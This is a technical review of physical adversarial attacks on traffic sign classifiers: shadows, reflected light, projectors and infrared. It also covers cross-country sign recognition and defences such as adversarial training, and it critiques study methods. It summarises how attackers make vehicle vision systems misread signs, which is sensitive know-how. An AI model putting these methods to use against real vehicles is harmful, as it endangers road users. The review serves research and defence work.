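Chance in the search appears to have little effect on the success rate, since the triangle attack succeeded on 97.95% of LISA images and 90.80% of GTSRB images in a separate comparison of polygon shapes. Extending the attack had a larger effect, especially on GTSRB. Allowing 100 runs per image raised success to 99.18% on LISA and 93.22% on GTSRB, and using nine-sided polygons raised it to 99.59% and 97.59%. The two headline figures are therefore minimum estimates of how often a harmful shadow exists.

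*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) probably doesn't independently confirm the GTSRB figure, though it used the original attack code and data split to test a defence. Its results for the undefended GTSRB network match the original ones to two decimal places at all twelve shadow strengths. A new run of a random search would be very unlikely to produce such a match, so Wang, Mayor and colleagues almost certainly copied the original figures.

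The shadow attack's higher success rate on LISA-CNN (98.23%) than on GTSRB-CNN (90.47%) does not show that training on LISA makes a network more sensitive to shadows, because the two networks also differ in architecture.

### Shadows on real signs

For a physical attack, Zhong and colleagues first cast an arbitrary shadow on the sign to measure *k*. They then search for a triangle that works on average across the original image and ten copies altered in resolution, brightness, perspective, motion blur and *k*. Once they find a triangle that causes a wrong label, they run a second search to raise the classifier's confidence in that label. This makes the error consistent from frame to frame, although the attacker can't choose the wrong label in advance.

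The researchers tested this outdoors on one "speed limit 25" sign, using a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow. They recorded 220 frames as the camera moved towards the sign and drew a box around the sign in each. The classifier mislabelled every frame, 211 of them (95.91%) as "speed limit 35". A majority vote across the frames would therefore have returned "speed limit 35".

Indoors, they placed four signs in a dark stairwell, cast the shadows with a flashlight and recorded 100 frames of each.

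| Sign | Frames mislabelled | Commonest wrong label | Frames with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 25 | 100% | Speed limit 35 | 88% |
| Speed limit 30 | 100% | Speed limit 35 | 93% |
| Speed limit 35 | 95% | Speed limit 30 | 71% |
| Speed limit 45 | 100% | Signal ahead | 76% |

Zhong and colleagues describe no videos of the signs without shadows or with randomly placed triangular shadows, so the camera or the dim stairwell may have caused some of the errors. All 220 outdoor frames show one sign with one shadow. The sticker tests also lacked a control with random placement.

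An outdoor shadow that causes errors doesn't last long, because the sun moves. Zhong and colleagues simulated a board fixed one metre in front of eight German speed limit signs, with the shadow designed to cause an error at 8:30 in the morning. The errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. On the "speed limit 30" sign, for example, they began at 8:28:07 and ended at 8:30:52. An attacker could time such a shadow for rush hour. For tests of natural shadows, one photograph of a partly shaded sign is weak evidence of how a classifier will label the same sign ten minutes later.

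### Adding light instead of removing it

A bright patch on a sign can also create a false edge, but multiplying the lightness channel by a factor above 1 doesn't simulate it well. A factor of 1.5 would raise the lightness of black paint only from 5 to 7.5, whereas a real beam can produce a visible reflection on it. Strong light also makes red paint look less saturated, and changing only the lightness can't reproduce this.

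Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, therefore trained a second neural network, a light generator, to draw the patch:

*x*′ = *x* + *G*(*x*, *M*)

Here *x* is the original image, *M* is a mask marking the lit circle, and *G* is the change in pixel values that the generator predicts. For the tests on stored images, the researchers chose four images from each class, adjusted the colours by hand until the light looked natural, and placed the lit circle at 100 random positions on each. The generator learned from these edited images, so how realistic its output looks depends on their judgement of what looked natural.

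The search adjusts the circle's centre and radius. It changes each value slightly, measures how the classifier's error changes, and steps in the direction that increases the error fastest. If the error barely changes, the search restarts from a random position. This is zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient from outputs alone. Zhong and colleagues had found this kind of method unreliable for triangles.

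Hsiao and colleagues attacked LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and a second design that they trained separately on each dataset. These are the success rates with 120 queries per image:

| Network | "Day" images | "Night" images |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| Second design, trained on LISA | 73.0% | 98.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 65.1% | 94.2% |
| Second design, trained on GTSRB | 60.9% | 93.4% |

The study's summary gives a success rate above 70% on all the digital datasets, but that holds only with 400 queries, where the lowest of the eight results is 71.9%.

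"Day" and "night" here refer to brightness, not the time of day. Images with an average lightness above 60 count as day, those between 10 and 30 count as night, and the researchers discarded the rest. A sign in deep shade at noon could therefore count as night.

Hsiao and colleagues write that the attack grows stronger at night on GTSRB but not on LISA, and suggest that LISA's many night images make its networks more robust in the dark. Their results for LISA-CNN support this, since its error rate rose by only 5 points, but the attack's success rate against the second design rose from 73.0% to 98.8%, almost as much as on GTSRB, which contradicts their claim.

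A weak search can miss errors, as a comparison of light shapes shows. On 100 LISA images, attacks using circles succeeded 63.2% of the time and those using ellipses 50.5%. Every circle is also an ellipse, so a perfect search over ellipses would do at least as well. But an ellipse has five parameters to a circle's three, and 120 queries were evidently too few to find the best values. A tester should keep increasing the number of queries until the success rate levels off, and publish the rate at each number of queries.

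For the physical test, the researchers reflected sunlight onto four campus signs with a round mirror by day and used a flashlight at night. They filmed each sign for 20 seconds beforehand to adapt the light generator to that sign. All four signs produced errors under both kinds of light, but with only four signs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 51% to 100%. The labels named in the study, such as "general caution", belong to GTSRB, so the experiment supports the attack on networks trained on German signs but doesn't test LISA-CNN on a real sign.

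### Projectors, coloured mirrors and infrared lamps

A projector gives the attacker far more control than a shadow or a circle of light. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) aimed one at a 60 cm stop sign from 2 metres away. They first projected 27 plain colours and filmed the results to predict what colour the camera would record when any given colour was projected onto red or white paint. They then used a white-box attack to compute the pattern to project.

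Daylight limits the attack because the projector can only add to the light already on the sign. At 120 lux, the light level of a dimly lit room, the attack succeeded in over 99% of frames on LISA-CNN. The network was still vulnerable at 300 lux, but the success rate had dropped markedly by 600 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues give about 18,000 lux as the light level on a sunny day.

They also tested a moving car shortly before sunset, again at about 120 lux. The car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on, and the attack succeeded on LISA-CNN in every frame from 18 metres to about 7. They had computed the pattern indoors, so it also worked in a different setting. But their measure of success favours the attacker, because it counts every frame that the classifier doesn't label "stop" with at least 50% confidence. A "stop" label at 45% therefore counts as an error. LISA-CNN also missed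 the sign in some frames without any projection.

In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) used reflected sunlight, placing a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a mirror to cast a coloured shape onto an object. Their success rates for traffic signs come from 200 stored images of stop signs. Against LISA-CNN, the attack succeeded on 68.5% of the images with triangles, 92.5% with rectangles, 93.5% with pentagons and 97.5% with hexagons. Against GTSRB-CNN, it succeeded on 100% with all four shapes. GTSRB-CNN was therefore more vulnerable than LISA-CNN to this attack, although it was less vulnerable to shadows.

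Infrared light is useful to an attacker because drivers can't see it. Zimmer and colleagues print a pattern of small squares on transparent film and shine an infrared flashlight through it, using equipment costing less than $50. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter. In simulations on LISA-CNN, up to 98.49% of attempts to make the model classify a stop sign as a chosen speed limit succeeded. The rate dropped to 59% or less as the simulated ambient light rose towards 5,000 lux.

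### Four modern networks under light and shadow

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested the shadow and natural-light attacks on the same four larger backbones that they also tested with RP2 patterns. The following results are for networks trained in the ordinary way, without the researchers' own training method.

| Backbone | LISA, clean | LISA, light | LISA, shadow | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, light | GTSRB, shadow |
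|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.3% | 48.4% | 61.6% | 96.0% | 75.8% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 98.6% | 42.3% | 58.4% | 96.1% | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Swin-T | 98.7% | 40.8% | 60.5% | 99.5% | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.9% | 43.3% | 60.2% | 99.0% | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| Average | 98.9% | 43.7% | 60.2% | 97.6% | 74.1% | 64.3% |

Nearly all the clean scores are close to 99%, so they don't reveal these failures. Under the light attack, networks trained on LISA scored 30 points lower on average than those trained on GTSRB. Under the shadow attack, the gap was only 4 points, and both ResNets scored slightly higher when trained on LISA. This suggests that LISA does not cause a general weakness to lighting, which would be expected to appear under both attacks.

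MohajerAnsari and colleagues made the altered LISA images by attacking LISA-CNN and the altered German images by attacking GTSRB-CNN, then reused both sets on all four backbones. The strength of these transfer attacks depends on the network they were made for, so even the 30-point gap doesn't show that LISA caused the weakness.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the light attack fools LISA-CNN on 82.2% of images and GTSRB-CNN on 65.1%, the daytime rates that Hsiao and colleagues measured, and that a new network, whichever dataset it was trained on, mislabels 70% of the images that fooled the original target and 5% of the rest. Its accuracy would be 42% on the LISA images and 53% on the German ones, an 11-point gap even though the new network was equally vulnerable in both cases. The real gap is larger, but the altered images could also differ in the size and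 brightness of the lit patch, and distinguishing 16 American classes is a different task from distinguishing 43 German ones.

For the same reason, the backbones' 60% accuracy under shadow does not prove that they are more robust than LISA-CNN, whose accuracy fell below 2% when Zhong and colleagues attacked it directly. Nobody searched for the shadows that would most reduce each backbone's accuracy. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave attacks with direct access to the backbone to future work.

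### What a controlled comparison would need

Pavlitska and colleagues used printed patterns instead of light, but their method could serve as a model for a controlled comparison because they trained every architecture on both LISA and GTSRB. They computed patterns for a stop sign, printed the results and moved a camera towards them. The effect of the training dataset depended on the architecture. With LISA-CNN's architecture, both a subtle and a conspicuous pattern produced the chosen wrong label in 100% of frames after training on LISA. After training on GTSRB, the rates were 1.71% for the subtle pattern and 39.14% for the conspicuous one. An architecture with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to shift and straighten the sign before classification, gave the opposite result for the conspicuous pattern, with 0% after training on LISA and 100% after training on GTSRB.

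A network's architecture probably affects its robustness to lighting changes too. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested simulated shadows and light patches on GTSRB and another sign dataset, and found that networks with spatial transformers were the most robust.

A fair test of whether LISA makes networks weaker under light or shadow would take these steps:

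1. Match the training sets. Use the same number of classes and of physical signs per class, with the same crop margins, and convert both sets to greyscale in one version of the test.
2. Train every architecture on both sets several times, since two runs of one design can differ.
3. Apply the same large collection of random shadows and light patches to both test sets. The share of errors gives the average case.
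4. Attack every trained network directly, with the same shapes, shadow strengths and number of queries. This estimates the worst case.
5. For transfer attacks, make images against every network and test them on all the others. Compare only pairs with the same architectures on both sides, and report how often each attack fooled its original target.
6. Count only images that the network classified correctly before the change.
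7. Test all the networks on new photographs of stop signs, which look alike in both countries, with the same real shadows and lamps.

If networks trained on LISA did worse than the other group in the third step, they would be more sensitive to ordinary lighting. If they did worse only in the fourth step, ordinary shadows would affect both groups about equally, but an attacker would more often find a shadow that causes an error in the networks trained on LISA.

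## Testing on signs from other countries

LISA contains only Californian signs, so a foreign sign may be new to a classifier trained on it, whereas a shadow or sticker only changes how a familiar sign looks. Some foreign signs have the same meaning as a LISA sign but a different design, some have no LISA counterpart, and some show a familiar number in another unit. Testers have to separate these cases before counting errors, because a single accuracy figure combines them.

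### What changes at a border

By 2015, 62 countries had ratified the Vienna Convention, most of them in Europe and Asia. Møgelmose and colleagues add that Japan and Australia largely follow its designs without ratifying it, while most of the Americas do not. They compare three American signs with their European counterparts. The warning sign for a left-hand bend is a yellow diamond in California and a red-edged triangle in Europe. The "keep right" sign is a white rectangle in California and a blue circle in Europe. An American speed limit sign is a white rectangle with the words "speed limit" above the number, while a European one is a red-edged circle containing only the number.

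Language matters most for American signs, because many of them use only text where a European sign would use a pictogram. Even the stop sign, which looks the same in California and Germany, has local wording in China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia, as *TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma et al., 2024) shows.

Speed limit units also vary by country, and the design of a sign does not show which unit applies. Britain posts miles per hour in red-edged circles, and Canada posts kilometres per hour on white rectangles much like American ones. A car has to get the unit from its location or a map.

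Some sign designs are harder to detect than others, even for a detector trained on them. Møgelmose and colleagues trained the same type of detector separately on German and American signs. They scored it by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100 if it finds every sign and reports nothing else. On German signs, it scored 100 for warning triangles and 99.86 for prohibition circles. On American signs, it scored 98.98 for yellow diamonds, about 96 for stop signs and under 90 for speed limits, whose white rectangles blend into the street. A network may therefore score lower on foreign signs because they are harder, not because they are unfamiliar. To find out which, a tester needs a second network of the same design trained on the foreign signs.

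### A redrawn sign, an unknown sign and a wrong unit

A classifier can fail on a sign from another country when it has learned the sign's meaning from a different design. For example, a network trained on LISA has a class for "signal ahead" but has never seen that warning in a red-edged triangle. Training on images of the new design can fix this without changing the list of classes.

LISA has no class for some foreign signs, such as those for road works or slippery roads. A network with only LISA's classes must mislabel these signs unless it can reject the image. Better training on the known classes cannot prevent this.

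If a network trained on LISA labels a German 30 km/h sign "speed limit 30", it has read the number correctly. But a car that interprets the label as 30 mph would drive at 48 km/h, about 60% over the limit. This unit error occurs after classification, so the fix belongs in the software that uses the label.

The table compares the usual 16 LISA classes with the 43 classes of GTSRB, the German benchmark.

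| LISA class | German counterpart | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Nothing in the design |
| Yield | Yield | The German sign has no word on it |
| Pedestrian crossing, signal ahead, school, turn right | Warnings of pedestrians, signals, children and a right-hand bend | Yellow sign becomes a red-edged triangle, with a new pictogram |
| Keep right | Keep right | White rectangle becomes a blue circle |
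| Speed limit 30 | Speed limit 30 | Shape, wording and unit |
| Speed limits 25, 35 and 45, school speed limit 25, added lane, merge, lane ends, stop ahead | None | |

Seven LISA classes have a German counterpart with roughly the same meaning, and one shares only its number with a German class. A network trained on LISA has no class for the other 35 German signs. Some pairings are debatable. For example, "Lane ends" resembles the German warning that the road narrows, but a road can narrow without losing a lane.

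### How to score the test

1. Map each foreign class to a home class by meaning. Record whether the design is the same, and mark classes with no counterpart as unknown.
2. Measure accuracy on the shared classes, at home and abroad, using the same list of classes both times. Leave all the network's outputs available. If the tester removes the classes that don't exist abroad, the network can no longer choose them by mistake, and the score rises.
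3. Measure the share of unknown signs that the network rejects.
4. Convert every speed limit to one unit and count the correctly read numbers that give a wrong speed.
5. Combine the results in proportion to how often each kind of sign occurs on the foreign roads.

Leaving units aside, the combined accuracy is

*A* = *s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *r*

where *s* is the share of signs in shared classes, *a* the accuracy on those signs, and *r* the share of unknown signs that the network rejects.

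Suppose a car passes 1,000 foreign signs, 600 of them in shared classes, and the classifier labels 80% of those 600 correctly. If it never rejects a sign, it mislabels all 400 signs in unknown classes, so its overall accuracy is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%. If 100 of the 480 correctly labeled signs are speed limits that the car then interprets in the wrong unit, only 380 signs, or 38%, give the car correct information.

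LISA-CNN has no output for "none of these". The simplest way to add rejection is to discard any label whose confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose a threshold rejects half the unknown signs but also discards a tenth of the correct labels. The classifier then handles 432 + 200 = 632 images correctly, or 63%. A classifier that rejected every image would still score 40%, so a tester should always publish *a* and *r* beside the combined figure.

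The tester should set the confidence threshold on US signs, because tuning it on the foreign test set would inflate the result. LISA's 30 least common sign types, with 889 images, can serve as unknown signs, since a network trained on the usual 16 classes has not seen them. Even a high threshold may not be enough, because networks can be confident and wrong. LISA-CNN, for example, confidently misclassified the merge sign with a snowball on it.

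Another option is to train a class for everything else. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues did this in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), which introduced a collection of street images from around the world. Their small classifier has 313 outputs for known signs and one for "other-sign". They leave that class out of their main score, though, so correct rejections don't count towards it.

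Their counts show that unknown signs are common. The fully labelled images contain 257,543 signs, of which 85,122 were too small, blurred or hidden to classify. Only 82,724 of the remaining 172,421 (48%) belong to one of the 313 classes. The rest include direction signs, highway shields and types that the researchers left for later. A LISA network's 16 classes would almost certainly cover a smaller share, so the 60% in the example above is high.

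### How label mapping changes the result

In the Mapillary dataset, Ertler and colleagues put signs with the same meaning in separate classes if they look different. American and European pedestrian warnings are therefore two classes, and a network trained only on one would always be marked wrong on the other. Anyone using the dataset to test a classifier across countries has to merge such classes by meaning but record each sign's design, so that signs with a different design can be scored separately.

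In the worldwide TS-1M collection, Zhao and colleagues put signs with the same meaning in one class and kept signs with different numbers, directions or vehicle types separate. Their rules don't cover units, so 30 km/h and 30 mph signs may share a class. If they do, a high score on TS-1M doesn't show that a classifier can tell the units apart.

Merging too many sign types into one class makes the task easier. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) combined LISA and GTSRB into 45 classes and grouped the yellow American signs into a single class, because types such as "intersection" had as few as 13 images. A network can identify that class by colour alone, without distinguishing a curve sign from a school sign.

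For vision-language models such as CLIP, the wording of the labels affects the score. CLIP turns the image and each class name into a list of numbers and picks the name whose numbers are most similar to the image's. When the TS-1M researchers trained and tested CLIP with the same class names and no other text, it scored 95.5%, but the score fell to 67.4% when they added descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule only at test time. A tester who renames classes while mapping them between countries could mistake the effect of the new wording for the effect of testing on another country's signs.

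### Austria and Germany, with only the pictogram changed

Images of signs from two countries normally also differ in camera, road and weather. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß removed those differences in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021). They compared the current Austrian, proposed new Austrian and current German pictograms for the same 24 signs. Eighteen of the signs are prohibitions, such as "no trucks", and six are warnings.

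The test images came from 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways, seven round and seven triangular. Software replaced the pictogram in each photograph and in its mirror image, then made 250 degraded copies with reduced resolution and one other defect, such as noise, blur or rain. The defects were identical for all three sets, including the pattern of the rain. Three repetitions produced 756,000 images in all.

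The researchers combined two architectures, three sets of pictograms and six choices of image quality, and trained each combination three times, for a total of 108 networks. They assigned whole photographs to training, validation or testing, which avoids the leakage that a random split would cause. The table gives the results for the architecture they discuss in most detail, trained on all levels of image quality.

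| Trained on | Tested on current Austrian | Tested on proposed Austrian | Tested on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.9% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Proposed Austrian | no test | 98.7% | 75.3% |
| German | 82.0% | 77.4% | 98.9% |

The networks did equally well on the sets they were trained on, so no set is harder than the others. They scored between 15 and 23 points lower when tested on a different set. Since nothing else in the images differed, the new drawings must have caused the drop.

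Clearer images did not close the gap between Austrian and German signs. When networks were trained and tested at the same level of image quality, the gap was 17 to 20 points at all five levels.

For the networks trained on German pictograms, four of the 24 classes accounted for about 61% of the errors. Accuracy on those four was 1%, 36%, 42% and 57%, while the other 20 averaged nearly 92%, so the overall accuracy of 82% hides large differences between signs. The networks did worst on the Austrian "no trucks with trailers" sign, which they got right only 1.1% of the time and often labelled "no trucks". The German pictogram shows the whole truck, while the current Austrian one shows only a small part of it. Maletzky and colleagues suspect that this difference matters, because the networks relied heavily on the front of the truck.

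People can't reliably predict which sign designs will cause classification errors. Maletzky and colleagues expected the German set to look more like the proposed Austrian set than like the current Austrian set, but the networks transferred better between the German and current Austrian sets. The researchers have no explanation for this result.

They also traced the networks' decisions back to the pixels that influenced them most. On the sign warning of a wrong-way driver, the car at the top had no influence on any network's decision, and the arrow had almost none. The two cars at the bottom were enough to tell this sign from the other 23. Networks are trained to separate the classes on their list, so they can rely on any detail that does so, even if another country's version of the sign lacks it. A network with LISA's usual 16 classes has fewer signs to separate and could need even fewer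 details.

The experiment has two weaknesses. All the test images of a class come from one photograph and its mirror image, so the 1.1% is 17 correct answers among 1,500 versions of the same scene. Also, four of the 24 signs don't exist in Germany, so the researchers assembled two from parts of other German pictograms, substituted a similar warning for the third and copied the Austrian design for the fourth. The trailer sign, which produced the most striking failure, does exist in Germany.

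It is hard to say whether moving from Californian to German signs would lower a classifier's score on shared classes by more than 15 points. The drop could be larger because Maletzky and colleagues kept each sign's shape, border and colours the same, and all of these can change between California and Germany. But many of their signs differ only in the vehicle shown, which makes them easier to confuse than "keep right" and "signal ahead". Only two of their 24 signs, the pedestrian and children warnings, have a counterpart among the usual 16 LISA classes.

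A comparison within one country supports the view that sign design matters more than the source of the images. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) presents computer-generated images of German signs. In its tests, training on a different dataset with the same German classes lowered the score on the real photographs in GTSRB by only 1.2 points.

### Training on two countries and testing on eight

The TSCLIP study used real photographs of 46 common sign types from ten datasets. Nine of the datasets each come from a single country, and the tenth, Mapillary's, comes from around the world. No dataset contains all 46 types, and the American one, ARTS, has 27, so the researchers trained each model on two datasets and tested it on the other eight.

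TSCLIP itself is a version of CLIP that the researchers trained to retain what CLIP had learned from its original images and texts. After each pass through the training signs, they mixed the new weights with the original ones:

*θ*new = *β* · *θ*CLIP + (1 − *β*) · *θ*trained

The share of the original weights, *β*, shrinks as training goes on. The text labels are also longer, and describe each sign's appearance, its usual surroundings and the rule it stands for.

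These are results after training on Chinese and Slovenian signs:

| Model | All eight test sets | American signs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 21.2% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 57.9% | 26.0% |
| Swin-T | 61.1% | 23.7% |
| CLIP, no sign training | 19.6% | 27.0% |
| CLIP, ordinary training on signs | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| TSCLIP | 77.0% | 53.7% |

Every model in the table that was trained on signs did worse on American signs than on any of the other seven test sets. CLIP without sign training did better on American signs than all six image-only networks in the study, so what those networks learned from Chinese and Slovenian signs helped very little there. Only 9% of the test images are American, so these poor results barely lower the average.

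TSCLIP's advantage comes mostly from starting with CLIP. With ordinary training, CLIP reached 50.9% accuracy on American signs, and mixing weights and using longer labels added less than 3 points. TSCLIP still got almost half the American signs wrong, although Zhao and colleagues present it as robust across regions.

In a second experiment, the models were trained on both Russian and American signs. ResNet-50 then averaged 65.2% on the other eight datasets, with 72.1% on Chinese signs and 42.4% on Turkish ones. TSCLIP averaged 81.4%. This is the closest published result to a test of an American-trained network on foreign signs, but it probably overstates how well such a network would do, because the Russian dataset follows European designs, covers 44 of the 46 types and has 56,138 images in this collection, compared with 15,393 American ones.

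### TS-1M and the value of many countries

Two years later, TS-1M allowed the opposite test, in which a network trains on signs from almost everywhere except the target country. For each of nine national datasets, the researchers removed the whole dataset and every image from the same region in their other sources:

training images = all training images − (target dataset ∪ target region)

They then trained a new copy of each model on the remaining data and tested it on the target. When the target was the worldwide Mapillary dataset, they removed only that dataset. The table lists the results alongside those from TSCLIP for countries that appear in both.

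| Tested on | ResNet-50, trained on China and Slovenia | TSCLIP, trained on China and Slovenia | ResNet-50, trained on many regions | CLIP, trained on many regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.2% | 53.7% | 90.7% | 95.5% |
| Turkey | 33.1% | 72.3% | 90.2% | 97.7% |
| Russia | 57.1% | 81.1% | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Germany | 60.0% | 87.1% | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Iran | 67.8% | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.5% |
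| Belgium | 74.4% | 78.7% | 95.1% | 96.2% |

Across all ten targets, ResNet-50 averaged 89.0% and CLIP 93.5%. The two studies used different classes, test images and training settings, so the exact gains are not comparable. But ResNet-50 classified only one in five American signs correctly in TSCLIP, and about nine in ten signs in the later test, which had 454 classes instead of 46. Architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the poor results in TSCLIP. The range of signs in training must account for much of the difference.

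CLIP had the highest accuracy on nine of the ten targets, all except Germany. Its lead over ResNet-50 was largest on Polish signs, where CLIP scored 97.2% and ResNet-50 84.6%. On American signs, ConvNeXt, a modern network trained only on images, scored 95.2%, almost the same as CLIP's 95.5%, so CLIP's training on text seems to have added little there.

CLIP also performs poorly without training on signs. It scored 6.6% on the full TS-1M test set, far above the 0.2% expected from guessing among 454 classes but too low to be useful on a road. Using descriptions of the scene and the rule raised the score to only 9.7%.

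### Which similar signs stayed in training

The TS-1M results depend on what the researchers counted as the target's region, but they do not specify the regions' borders. If "region" means the country, the training set for the German test still contained Belgian, Polish, Slovenian and Swedish signs, many of which look nearly the same as German ones. The test would then show that a network can classify signs from a new country after training on signs from nearby countries.

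The American test has a similar problem, because the network had probably seen American-style signs in training even though American signs were withheld. TS-1M's sources include 204 Canadian images in CanadaTS and 2,217 in BritishTS, whose region the researchers give as "British". But the reference for BritishTS is a collection titled "British Columbia traffic signs", and British Columbia is a Canadian province. Even if the researchers removed all of North America for this test, a filter based on the region label would have left the BritishTS images in. TS-1M also includes images from Brazil and Indonesia, which use yellow diamonds for warnings as the United States does.

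The scores support the same conclusion. A network like ConvNeXt almost never predicts a class it had no training images for. Its score of 95.2% on the American test therefore implies that about 95% or more of the test images belong to classes that the remaining sources also contained. In TSCLIP, by contrast, the 46 common types accounted for 15,393 of the 36,187 signs in ARTS (43%) after cleaning. Either TS-1M's much longer list matches far more American signs with foreign ones, or the American test left out types that occur only in America.

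A stricter test would remove signs based on their visual design instead of their location. For the American test, the tester would exclude every country that uses yellow diamonds or white rectangular speed limit signs, then add those countries back one at a time. A jump in accuracy when Canada returned would show that the original result depended on near-copies of American signs. The tester should also search for identical images across the sources, since people often upload the same pictures under different names.

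A company can reduce the problem by collecting signs everywhere it plans to sell cars. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system developed with over 2,500 hours of driving data from more than 60 countries. The system combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and missed 0.49% of signs across 221,068 test sequences. That figure is for finding signs in countries the dataset covers, so it does not show how the system would perform in other countries.

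### What a network trained only on LISA would probably do abroad

There appears to be no published test of how a network trained only on LISA classifies another country's signs. A network with the usual 16 classes that never rejected an image could be right on at most seven of GTSRB's 43 sign types, because the other types have no equivalent class. Its balanced accuracy therefore could not exceed 16%. Counting "speed limit 30" as correct would raise that limit to 19%, but would hide the error of confusing km/h with mph.

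Of the seven, the network would probably do best on stop signs, whose design doesn't change, and fairly well on yield signs. The other five change in shape, colour and pictogram. Training on LISA's many greyscale images may have made the network rely less on colour, which could help with the warning signs, but it would still have to recognise a warning in a triangle instead of a diamond. The results from Austria and Germany make large losses likely, and ResNet-50 shows how large they can be: it scored 21% on American signs after training on Chinese and Slovenian ones. Neither result measures the loss for LISA-CNN.

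The experiment would take little work, because both datasets are public and the network is small. The German stop signs would serve as a control, but they must be the original German images, not the American ones that Eykholt and colleagues substituted. If LISA-CNN labelled 95% of the stop signs correctly but only 10% of the "keep right" signs, the change of design would be the likely cause. If it failed on both, the German camera or the way GTSRB crops its images would be a more likely cause, and the tester would have to address that before attributing the errors to differences in sign design.

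## Training for robustness and checking that it worked

Training on signs from many countries helps a classifier recognize unfamiliar designs but does not prepare it for stickers, shadows or beams of light. Defenses against these changes differ in how much they assume about the attack. Some prepare a network for a specific change, such as a small patch, while others use no attack images. A network trained to resist one kind of change may still fail under another, so a fair test includes attacks not covered in training.

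### Adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training does the same, but on the most harmful version of each image that the trainer can find:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over allowed *δ* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The inner maximum is an attack that searches, for each image *x* with correct label *y*, for the allowed change *δ* that most increases the loss *J*. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the loss on the altered images. Changes that raised the loss before a weight update may not raise it afterward, so the trainer has to repeat the attack for every batch. With seven attack steps per image, training takes roughly eight times as long as standard training.

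The result depends heavily on which changes the trainer allows. In the usual version, every pixel may change by up to *ε*. Wu and colleagues trained LISA-CNN this way in 2019, raising *ε* in stages from 4 to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. When they altered every pixel by up to 16, the network kept 54% accuracy, compared with 5% for an ordinary network. But with simulated stickers on stop signs, it was right only 42.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary network.

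Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between stickers, which alter a few pixels a lot, and this training, which prepares a network for small changes across the whole image. Training with a larger *ε* did not solve the problem, and at *ε* = 32, accuracy on unaltered signs fell to 66%.

### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu and colleagues therefore changed what the inner attack may do. Their attacker places one small rectangle anywhere on the image and fills it with any pattern. Training repeats these steps:

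1. Slide a grey 7×7 square, about 5% of the 32×32 image, across the picture two pixels at a time, and record the loss at each position.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Use projected gradient descent, here with 30 steps, to replace the grey with the most harmful pattern.
4. Train the network on the altered image with its correct label.

A faster version uses the gradient to pick ten promising positions and tries the grey square only in those. The table compares both versions with other methods on the 40 LISA stop signs. One of those methods, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label.

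| Training method | All 16 classes, unaltered | Stop signs, unaltered | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 100% | 25% |
| Adversarial, every pixel | 96.95% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.22% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Worst rectangle, ten positions | 95.82% | 100% | 84% |
| Worst rectangle, all positions | 92.51% | 100% | 90.5% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they came from a stricter test than many later ones. Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 attack steps directly against each defended network. They also used the sticker layout of Eykholt and colleagues, which has several small rectangles instead of the single square used in training.

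The 90.5% is probably somewhat high, because it is the best of eight results from the full search. Wu and colleagues varied the rectangle's shape and the number of attack steps in training, and accuracy on the same 40 signs ranged from 71% to 90.5%. For the square, accuracy was 85%, 79%, 90.5% and then 88.5% as the number of steps increased, which looks more like chance than a trend. The average of all eight results is 82%, still well above the 62.5% for smoothing.

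The most robust version also made many more errors on ordinary signs. Accuracy dropped from 98.69% to 92.51%, which raised the number of errors from 15 to 86 in 1,148 validation images. If attacks are rare, those extra errors could do more harm than the stickers would.

### Training on shadows

The same approach works for shadows, but finding the most harmful triangular shadow for every training image takes a long time. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a random shadow to each image in every training pass, varying its position and darkness. Shadow attacks on the retrained networks succeeded less often and took longer, though the networks were slightly less accurate on clean images.

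Wang and colleagues reported that networks trained on images with random shadows were still only about 40% accurate under attack on LISA and 25% on GTSRB. This training mostly prepares a network for typical shadows, whereas the attacker looks for an unusual one.

Wang and colleagues instead gave the network extra versions of each image, such as a map of its edges or a black and white copy made with an adaptive threshold. The threshold compares each pixel with its surroundings, so dark lettering can stay black and its background white even in shade. With the edge map, accuracy on GTSRB was 78% under the shadow attack and 98% on clean images.

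### Proving that a patch cannot matter

All these results come from attacks that failed, and a better attack might succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change of a certain kind can alter the label. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced one that works with any classifier and protects against a single patch of limited size.

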